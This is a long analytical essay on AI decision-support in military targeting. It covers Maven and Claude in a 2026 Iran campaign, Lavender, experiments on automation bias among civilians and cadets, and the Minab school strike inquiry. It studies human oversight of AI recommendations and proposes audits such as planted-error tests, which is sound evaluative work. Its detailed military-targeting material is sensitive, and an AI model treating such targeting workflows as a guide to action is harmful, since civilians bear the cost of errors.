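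The Washington Post connected the first day's count to Maven in a story that The News reprinted as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The story relied partly on unnamed people. Two of them said, in a passage excerpted on the links page skybrian, that Maven, with Claude, had suggested "hundreds of targets" during planning for a possible strike, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. It isn't clear how many of these suggestions were among the thousand targets US forces struck, or how many the planners already had on file.

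CSIS goes further and calls 1,000 targets in a day "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before the Maven Smart System. NGA officials make a similar claim in Manson's book, but accounts of it differ. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* reports that computer vision took American forces from "hitting" fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models raised the number to 5,000. GZERO Media describes 1,000 and 5,000 as the number of targets the system could "process". GZERO's version is more plausible, since US forces in Iran averaged fewer than 400 strikes a day with the language models already in use.

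The introduction to an interview with Manson, reposted by Techyes, also casts doubt on the tenfold comparison. It describes the first day in Iran as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If "scale" means targets struck in a similar period, American forces hit more than 500 in Iraq without Maven, and the increase would be less than twofold. The tenfold figure could still be right for something narrower, such as the number of new targets a staff can find and prepare within a day, but neither CSIS nor the retellings of the NGA claim define it that way.

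### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco's comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Her team interviewed current and former members of the 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The interviews were not for attribution, and many interviewees had helped build the system. Probasco writes that the corps matched the "performance" of the 2003 cell, but gives no measure of it and cites no test report. Performance could mean targets per hour, the time from detection to firing, or something else.

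The two staff counts may not cover the same kinds of work. Probasco puts roughly 20 people "in" the corps's targeting cell, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. If the larger number includes people who collected and prepared intelligence elsewhere, a fair comparison would also count the people who did this work for the corps, including those who labelled images and maintained the software. At least 21 companies helped develop the software. The staff saving might still be very large, but it would probably be smaller than a hundredfold.

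The soldiers in the exercises also had an easier job in some respects than the 2003 cell, which worked during an invasion. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, so no wrong decision could kill a civilian and no enemy was trying to kill the soldiers.

Later versions dropped these conditions. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload" as the Iraq cell. In Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Palantir's Chad Wahlquist recalls seeing "stats" in which 2,000 intelligence officers had been reduced to 20. He doesn't mention the exercise, and he describes all 2,000 staff as intelligence officers.

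Army leaders also hope that a firing unit will one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco presents this number as a goal, though people sometimes quote it as if Maven had achieved it. If a cell of 20 people shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if every decision needed two people.

### From twelve hours to one minute

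Whitworth's claim that one cell had cut its work from hours to minutes also came from an exercise. Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, made the most precise claim of this kind at a conference in August 2024. He said the "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise and now took less than one minute.

The baseline came from the exercise with the inflatable tank, which was the first attempt at connecting the systems, when delays are likely to be longest. The improvement is real and useful, because a launcher can drive away in 12 hours. But it is mostly an improvement in how fast data moves between systems, and is little evidence of how long anyone spent considering whether to fire.

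Claims from the Iran war are vaguer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said AI could help his planners do days or hours of work in seconds (Defense One, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes a video briefing in which Cooper said the tools help staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", so he may have meant searching and sorting. One of the Washington Post's unnamed sources said the tools had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. As reported, neither Cooper's claim nor the source's included a baseline or a measured task.

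A unit that saves 12 hours on moving data could spend ten minutes on a second analyst's opinion and still be far faster than before. None of these speed claims shows whether units do this.

### Whether a short review is a poor review

Some targets need little review time. If analysts have watched a missile base for months, and lawyers and commanders have already approved the strike, the last reviewer may only need to confirm that the coordinates are right and no civilians have arrived. An experienced analyst can recognise a tank in open ground in a few seconds, and can reject an obvious error, such as a cloud labelled as a bus, even faster. Requiring ten minutes for each of these would take time away from the difficult cases.

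This defence requires that someone has done the earlier work and that it is still up to date. It applies better to a pre-planned missile site in Iran than to the junior men on Lavender's list, whom the army had not routinely tracked before the war. If B. is right, there was no thorough earlier review of many of these men for the 20-second check to confirm.

Review time limits what a person can examine. In 20 seconds, nobody can read a file of intercepted calls, compare it with another source and consider whether a phone has changed hands. But B.'s account would be almost as troubling if he had spent five minutes on each target and confirmed only that the target was male, because a target's sex is such weak evidence of membership in an armed group. A long review can also be worthless if the reviewer spends it rereading the same outdated record.

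### How to measure the review

Time-stamped logs would let review times be based on records instead of people's memories. A useful log would cover every stage and record who opened which evidence, for how long, and what they decided. An auditor could then separate new targets from previously vetted ones and see whether difficult cases got more time. An image can stay open while the analyst is away, and a log can't show what the analyst was thinking. But it would show whether an analyst approved a target without opening any of the intelligence behind it.

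Rejection rates can be combined with error rates to estimate the minimum share of recommendations that are wrong but approved. If *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *q* is the share that reviewers reject, this minimum is *w* − *q*, which assumes that every rejection is correct. If 10 percent of Lavender's names were wrong, as in the army's own sample, and reviewers rejected 2 percent, at least 8 percent of the list would be wrong names that reviewers had approved, or at least 2,960 people on a list of 37,000.

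A high rejection rate is harder to interpret. Reviewers who reject 10 percent of names may have removed all the mistakes, or they may have rejected genuine militants and approved every mistake. A low rate can be good if nearly all the recommendations are correct. To interpret the rate, an auditor needs a reliable estimate of *w*, preferably from people who did not build the system or approve its targets.

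The most direct method is to insert recommendations that the testers know are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of luggage. If testers hide 30 wrong recommendations among 1,000 and the reviewers catch 24, their catch rate is 80 percent. Even a perfect score on 30 leaves some doubt, because a team that misses one error in ten would still catch all 30 about 4 percent of the time.

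The testers also need to include known correct targets, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. The inserted mistakes have to resemble real ones. B.'s check might catch a woman's phone on the list, but it would miss a man carrying his brother's phone, the kind of mistake B. said was most common. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so testers should insert errors rarely and without warning.

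Inserting false targets during a war would be dangerous if one reached a unit that can fire, so testers would have to use a copy of the queue that isn't connected to any such unit. Testing is simpler in an exercise such as Scarlet Dragon, where the 18th Airborne Corps already uses practice targets. Its testers could add a few civilian trucks, record how long the staff spend on each, and find out how fast the staff are working when they start approving the trucks as targets.

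## Experiments on how people respond to machine advice

Researchers already run small versions of the planted-error test in laboratories and online surveys. They give people recommendations that are sometimes wrong and count how often people follow the wrong ones. Few of these experiments have concerned weapons, and until recently even fewer involved soldiers. Since 2024 several teams have tested cadets and serving personnel, and found them less likely to follow wrong recommendations than critics of AI decision-support systems often assume.

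### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement. As an example of automation bias, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents involving the Patriot missile system in 2003, which killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification failed, and its operators habitually defaulted to the automated settings. As an example of algorithm aversion, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

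Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a reviewer never looks for the vehicles a detector missed.

The usual experiment tests for errors of commission. Participants first judge a case alone. They then receive advice, which the experimenters have made wrong in some cases, and either keep their answer or change it. When there are only two possible answers, the result depends on who was right at the start:

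| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer is right** | No conflict | Changing the answer suggests automation bias |
| **First answer is wrong** | Keeping the answer suggests algorithm aversion | No conflict, and the error stands |

Suppose a person working alone is right in a share *h* of cases. Let *A* be the share of cases in which the person is wrong and the machine right, and *B* the share in which the person is right and the machine wrong. If the person accepts a fraction *c* of the good corrections and a fraction *w* of the bad ones, then

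final accuracy = *h* + *cA* − *wB*.

For example, if a person is right 80 percent of the time, a machine is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, then *A* is 18 percent and *B* is 8 percent. The machine's accuracy stays the same, but the person's final accuracy depends on which corrections they accept. Someone who always follows the machine ends up at 90 percent. Someone who accepts every good correction and no bad ones reaches 98 percent. Someone who accepts a third of the good corrections and seven-eighths of the bad ones falls to 79 percent, slightly worse than with no machine.

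People also follow bad advice from colleagues, so a good experiment includes a human adviser who makes the same recommendations as the machine. Without this comparison, the experiment can't show whether people trust the advice because it comes from a machine.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and there was a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion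 was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, measured by an index that combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for people with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

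The theory is plausible, but the data support it only modestly. Changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice is right, so these rates measure reliance rather than automation bias. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so there is also little data at the top of the scale. The appendix has more relevant evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that led to the right answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. Knowing more about AI may help people tell good advice from bad.

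The participants' low skill is a bigger problem. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, and has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Participants followed the human analyst most often when both advisers were extensively tested, and the AI more often when both were still in testing, so they did not simply prefer machines.

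### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report much higher rates in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall which mark it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, then they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Before the task, the experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, so that they would take it seriously.

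The robot disagreed in half the rounds, regardless of the truth.

| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last row covers only the rounds in which the robot disagreed with the person. People almost never changed their answer when it agreed, so across all rounds its advice, which contained no information, reduced accuracy by about half as much, or roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online adults.

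The design also made the robot's objections wrong more often than right. It could be right to disagree only when the participant was wrong, which happened in about 28 percent of the students' rounds and 35 percent of the online adults'. Participants couldn't discover this, because nobody told them whether their answers were right. The robot had said that it was fallible but programmed to process such images, and the marks had vanished by the time it spoke. In the student experiment, people who gave in had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm. It is reasonable for someone that unsure to defer to a partner who seems competent.

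Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The experiment shows how readily people defer when they are uncertain and have nothing to check the advice against. An analyst with a name, a score and 20 seconds to decide may be in a similar position. The robot's appearance mattered little, since a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box still changed people's minds in 65 percent of disagreements. But no human adviser took part, so a confident human stranger might have had the same effect.

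Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. If the same holds in war, bad advice to spare a target may be more persuasive than bad advice to attack one.

### Serving personnel in Israel

By far the largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the lawyer Yahli Shereshevsky with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting system's interface and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference was greatest for strikes that would cause heavy collateral damage,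 and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

This experiment deserves more weight than any survey of the public because its participants served in the military whose use of such systems started much of the debate, and its interface resembled a real one. It is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers trust a recommendation more simply because a computer made it.

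The result Shereshevsky describes is a difference in approval rates between two sources, which is better evidence of aversion to machine advice than of whether participants would catch a wrong recommendation. Suppose participants approve 70 percent of strikes that analysts recommend and 60 percent of those the system recommends. They are more averse to the system's advice, but if half its recommendations were wrong, many of their approvals would still be mistakes. Likewise, if the extra information raised approval, it helped only where the recommendation was sound. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally taxing explanations increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

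The experiment also does not refute the officers who told Abraham that they barely checked the names Lavender produced. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions, in which participants could presumably refuse a strike without consequences. The officers said they had permission to skip such checks and were under pressure to find more targets. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute the fault to the organisation, not to operator bias, when its procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. Shereshevsky stresses that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

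### Cadets at West Point and in Australia

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer. When an AI gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of rounds and the civilians in 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

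The cadets also rightly gave weight to testing, changing their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had undergone extensive testing as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the result, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice against 52 percent for the civilians. The adjustment allows for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

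A second finding looks less sound. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals don't fit that description. The 516 rounds they count for the cadets are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice expected for 236 cadets (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). They therefore seem to count cadets as averse even when the cadets answered correctly, got advice that agreed, and kept their answer.

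A rough correction makes the cadets look better. If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, they changed their answer in 29 of those 258. If their first answers were as accurate as they had been in practice, only about 60 of the 258 needed changing, so the cadets accepted about half of the good corrections. On the same assumptions, they accepted 20 of about 200 bad ones, or one in ten. Their first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure, which would lower the share of good corrections they accepted. Still, the cadets seem to have been fairly good at telling good advice from bad.

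In an Australian experiment, machine advice, whether correct or incorrect, did not significantly change how often officer cadets made the right decision about whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 cadets 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. The clips showed a stranger approaching friendly soldiers, and the cadets, acting as remote gunners, could shoot or hold fire. The advice came as labels on some of the clips, like those a vision model produces.

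The cadets ignored the labels even though the task was not easy. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, they imply that the cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when he had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when he had a camera, meaning that they shot most of the men with cameras. Correct labels did not noticeably improve their decisions.

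Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, so the cadets may have ignored them entirely. The cadets could also see the man, unlike Holbrook's participants, who had to rely on memory. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed an effect of ten percentage points. A warning and a clear view may be enough to prevent automation bias, but they may also make the software useless.

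In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of longer acquaintance with an adviser. For three months, 62 American cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in simulated command exercises. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answers. Nearly all of these cadets changed their answers again when the adviser then recommended protecting civilians. The robot had about as much influence as the human, but the experiment did not measure error because the dilemma had no right answer.

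### Whether students and cadets can stand in for trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defend using the public as subjects by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The West Point results weaken that defence, because even cadets made far fewer errors of commission than civilians of their age. Although the public is a reasonable sample for studying what makes people rely on advice more or less, it is a poor one for estimating how often a trained crew will accept mistaken advice.

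Cadets are closer to targeting crews, but they have little experience, and those at West Point answered a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Experience could make crews better at spotting errors or more used to trusting their system. Studies of senior officers don't show which. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two American war colleges about what shapes their trust in AI, but trust is an attitude, and officers who say they are cautious may still approve whatever the system recommends.

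Two features of the experiments probably make people look more careful than they would be at work. In the aircraft and drone tasks, participants had to give an answer before they got any advice. Holbrook and colleagues mention deliberating before seeing the recommendation as a possible remedy for overtrust, so these experiments already include something close to that safeguard. An analyst using Maven or Lavender usually sees the yellow box or the name before forming a judgment. The design also leaves out errors of omission, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

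The other feature is how often the advice was wrong, which was about half the time in the aircraft task. A fielded system might be wrong one time in ten or less, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones. A crew that has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has had little practice at rejecting a bad one. No published experiment appears to have tested working targeting staff on their own system, over weeks, with known errors among the recommendations.

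### The Air Force's planning contests

The US Air Force has tested its planners against software, but it measured speed and the quality of plans. Its 2025 DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments compared ways of producing "courses of action", plans that specify which forces do what and when.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the second experiment, software produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of the plans would have worked. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* adds that two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par" with people. It also says that one adjustment would have raised the share of an algorithm's recommendations that were valid from 70 percent to over 90 percent, but the higher figure is a projection.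 If 30 percent of 6,000 solutions were invalid, there would be 1,800 to find, and checking all 6,000 at a minute each would take 100 hours. Major General Robert Claude said that people would have to keep checking for the foreseeable future.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those plans were "viable and tactically valid", according to Nellis Air Force Base. Software took less than a minute, and the best software reached 97 percent. Six industry teams and one Air Force squadron team brought tools, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026).

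It is unclear who scored the plans, what counted as viable, or whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. A program that calculates fuel, timing and routes had an obvious advantage if the scorers mainly checked those things, whereas 97 percent would be much more impressive if experienced officers judged the plans blind. Colonel John Ohlund, who announced the figures, directed the team that ran the experiment and has an interest in its success.

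The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't usually cover this kind of scenario, which may help explain the low human score. The tools' speed advantage is so large that it would probably remain even after accounting for these factors. But the tools are meant to advise planners, and the published figures compare the tools with people rather than measuring the quality of the final plans that planners produce with the software.

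### Scoring language models on the laws of war

Some researchers instead score a model's choices against the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is a benchmark that tests large language models on simulated military decisions. Its measures include a "Civilian Target Rate", for how readily a model chooses civilian targets, and the mean and maximum "simulated non-combatant casualty value", for how much civilian harm it tolerates. The casualty values are adapted from the kind of limit that armed forces have used in planning strikes.

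These measures detect failures that accuracy scores don't. A model could correctly identify a power station and then recommend bombing it when the law protects it. Two models could comply equally well with the ban on attacking civilians, while one regularly proposes strikes that would kill three bystanders and the other proposes strikes that would kill thirty. Separate scores distinguish a clear breach of the law from a questionable judgement about proportionality, on which lawyers may disagree.

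The scenario's writer sets the ground truth by deciding which objects are civilian and how many people a strike would kill. The benchmark therefore tests what a model does with correct information, not whether it would mistake a civilian truck for a military one. It scores the model without the officer who might reject the proposal, and its results apply only to the model versions tested.

### Supplying and withholding advice at random

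The direct way to test whether a system improves human decisions is to give staff its advice in a random selection of cases and withhold it in the rest. With enough cases, the two groups will be about equally difficult, so a difference in the error rate comes from the advice. The system's own accuracy isn't enough to determine this, because the result also depends on which corrections people accept. The trial also captures effects that occur before any advice arrives, such as people taking less care in their first look because they expect the machine to help.

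Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied a civilian trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge received an algorithm's risk assessment before setting bail. The algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The researchers had to account for missing evidence, because a court can only find out whether someone would commit a new offence by releasing them.

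Armed forces have a similar gap, since they seldom investigate the targets they reject. Randomisation partly solves this. In a hypothetical example, there are two random groups of 1,000 nominations, and later investigation reliably establishes the status of every approved target.

| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 250 |
| Approved but civilian | 30 | 40 |
| Approved and military | 270 | 210 |

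Nobody examined the rejected cases, so we don't know how many military targets each group contained, but random assignment makes the numbers about equal. The staff with advice therefore missed about 60 fewer military targets than the staff without it, and wrongly approved 10 fewer civilians.

Such a trial would need about 1,200 cases in each of its two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 16 to 12 percent. At the 80 sign-offs an hour that one Maven user reported, the 2,400 cases would take 30 hours of work, split among enough people that one person's habits don't dominate the result.

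In a real war, commanders would have a serious objection to withholding advice they believe saves lives, and a lawyer might object to supplying advice that nobody has shown to be reliable. Testers can avoid both problems by using an exercise or a set of old cases whose outcomes are well established. They could also include a third group of staff who record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. If that group made fewer mistakes than staff who saw the advice first, the military could reduce errors just by changing the order of these two steps.

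## Inquiries after a strike: the Minab school and the Barisha raid

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026). People with knowledge of the case have since blamed an old database, hurried commanders and the Maven Smart System. The US military has investigated but does not appear to have published its findings.

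### What an inquiry can establish

An inquiry works backwards from a known failure. Investigators can read the target file, find out who opened it and ask them what they thought they were looking at. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the formal investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. A test of a vision model covers only one stage of that process. An inquiry can also uncover causes that no tester would have thought to include, such as a note in the wrong database.

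An inquiry into one strike can't produce an error rate. The Minab school was one of more than 1,000 targets US forces hit on the first day, and investigators examined it because so many children died there. If the database had wrongly listed an empty warehouse as an arms depot, there would probably have been no inquiry, so the error rate can't be assumed to be one in 1,000. To estimate the rate, auditors would have to pick targets at random and examine each one as thoroughly as the school. If three in a sample of 100 were wrong, the rate for the whole list would probably be between 1 and 8 percent, or 10 to 80 targets in every 1,000.

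Finding the cause of one mistake also doesn't show how often that cause leads to mistakes. If investigators found that staff had spent two minutes on the school's file, that might explain how the mistake got through. It wouldn't show how often two-minute reviews miss mistakes, because staff may have spent two minutes on every file, including the files without mistakes.

### How the school stayed on the target list

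The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that the Iranians had fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016. They also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. A commercial image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), an account of a Bloomberg investigation. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

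American records still listed the building as military. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* quotes a person familiar with the process who thought that either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this entry.

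In June, Manson reported for Bloomberg that an analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the target database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies on manual entry. At least two of the tools analysts use to comment on images have never been connected to it. Staff reviewed the site several times in later years without correcting the entry. An automated replacement for the database is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

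The Decoder also cites a report that the targeting staff used seven-year-old images. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already visible from above, so their age can't fully explain the mistake. Either the images were too poor to show the markings, or nobody checked them to see whether the building was still military.

Officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer imagery, and CNN reported in July that they had been reminded to do so. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the platform staff use to develop targets had built-in alerts about old intelligence. Common Dreams quotes CNN's sources as saying that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the three sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", to avoid delaying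 the target lists at the start of the war.

Rechecking targets takes time. Manson reports that American intelligence needed more than a year to update several thousand North Korean targets after 2017. At that pace, 1,000 Iranian targets would have taken months. But the planning had lasted for months or longer, and commanders could have rechecked the oldest entries first. They could also have left those entries for later in the war, since buildings don't move. The Post reports that planners added hundreds of sites in the last weeks before the attack. It isn't clear whether the school was one of them, but if it was, there was less time to recheck it.

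Several people should have reviewed the entry before anyone fired a missile. If three reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one wrong target in 1,000 gets past all three. But their mistakes are closely related if they all consult the same database. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander who read an entry for a naval base will all believe the target is one, so three checks may catch few more errors than one. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a legal review based on the old classification would not have revealed the error.

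### How the explanation changed

Early accounts of a strike are often wrong. According to Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a first American assessment suggested that the missile was Iranian. Officials dismissed the assessment almost immediately, but President Trump blamed Iran anyway. It soon became fairly clear that the United States was responsible, since it was the only country in the war using Tomahawks, but the cause remained unclear. Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) argued in Semafor that the software was not to blame, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources put part of the blame on how people had used it.

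| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Explanation | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The New York Times | CENTCOM officers used outdated DIA data, and a fault in new technology was unlikely | People briefed on the preliminary inquiry |
| 18 March | Albergotti | Analysts missed visible changes, and AI was not to blame | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign |
| 26 June | Manson | The analyst's note never reached the target database | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
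| 7 July | CNN | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources |
| 18 September | Bloomberg, as told by Torpey | Bad intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on Maven | Officials involved in the unreleased review |

The officials who told The New York Times that a technology fault was unlikely also said they didn't yet know why nobody had double-checked the data. People may have expected the software to do the checking, so the officials' view of the software was provisional.

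Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an automated comparison of satellite images or a simple web search could have revealed the school. He may be right, but the system in use could still have contributed to the strike, even if a different use of AI might have prevented it. Much of his account also describes normal practice. He says reviewers "would have" looked at the targets again in the last day or two, but only an inquiry can establish whether they did so here.

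Klare noted in May that critics were already blaming overreliance on AI for targeting errors in Iran. The September account gave this claim its first real support. Bloomberg's sources said that staff had fed the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. Some people at CENTCOM trusted the system too much, and some expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey adds that it isn't clear why.

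If this is accurate, it was an error of omission, a type of error that the experiments on cadets and the public mostly left out, so their fairly reassuring results are of little comfort here.

The September account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, in which staff did receive alerts. Senior commanders may have seen the warnings while more junior staff relied on Maven. Or the warnings may have appeared on one platform and been lost when the records moved to another. In that case, the people who connected the two platforms would share the blame. The published accounts don't make clear whether the platform with the alerts was part of Maven. Investigators could settle this by finding out what was on each person's screen.

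Bloomberg's sources also blamed staff cuts, saying that CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one and that nobody from such a team had reviewed the site. TribLIVE reports that a CENTCOM spokesman denied that only one person was assigned to this work. It also quotes a former official as saying that updates to the no-strike lists had stopped. An up-to-date list could have saved the school only if someone had known to add the school to it.

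### The unpublished report

Manson reports that Admiral Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April. In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the report, which examined CENTCOM's decisions, was still with CENTCOM.

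CENTCOM had also not ordered the third and final stage of the usual battle damage assessment, Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In that stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The first two stages took less than a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. Cohen's sources called the lack of a third stage unprecedented for such a notable strike. They suspected that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage assessment by the DIA, whose director later lost his job, contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities.

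A US official, however, told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the agencies that normally do that work might have had a role in the strike. This is a decent reason not to let the DIA judge its own data, but it doesn't explain why CENTCOM restricted the interview material to a handful of officers while other commanders, who could have learned from it, were still choosing targets in Iran.

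Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By then it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Representative Jason Crow had asked for a release date by 26 October. The elections have passed, and the report still does not appear to be public.

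With no official findings to cite, public figures have offered opinions. On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said he believed that a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is probably right, and Cooper had said in March that people always make the final decision. But Bloomberg's sources complained that people had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, not that Maven had ordered the attack.

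### The UN mission's finding

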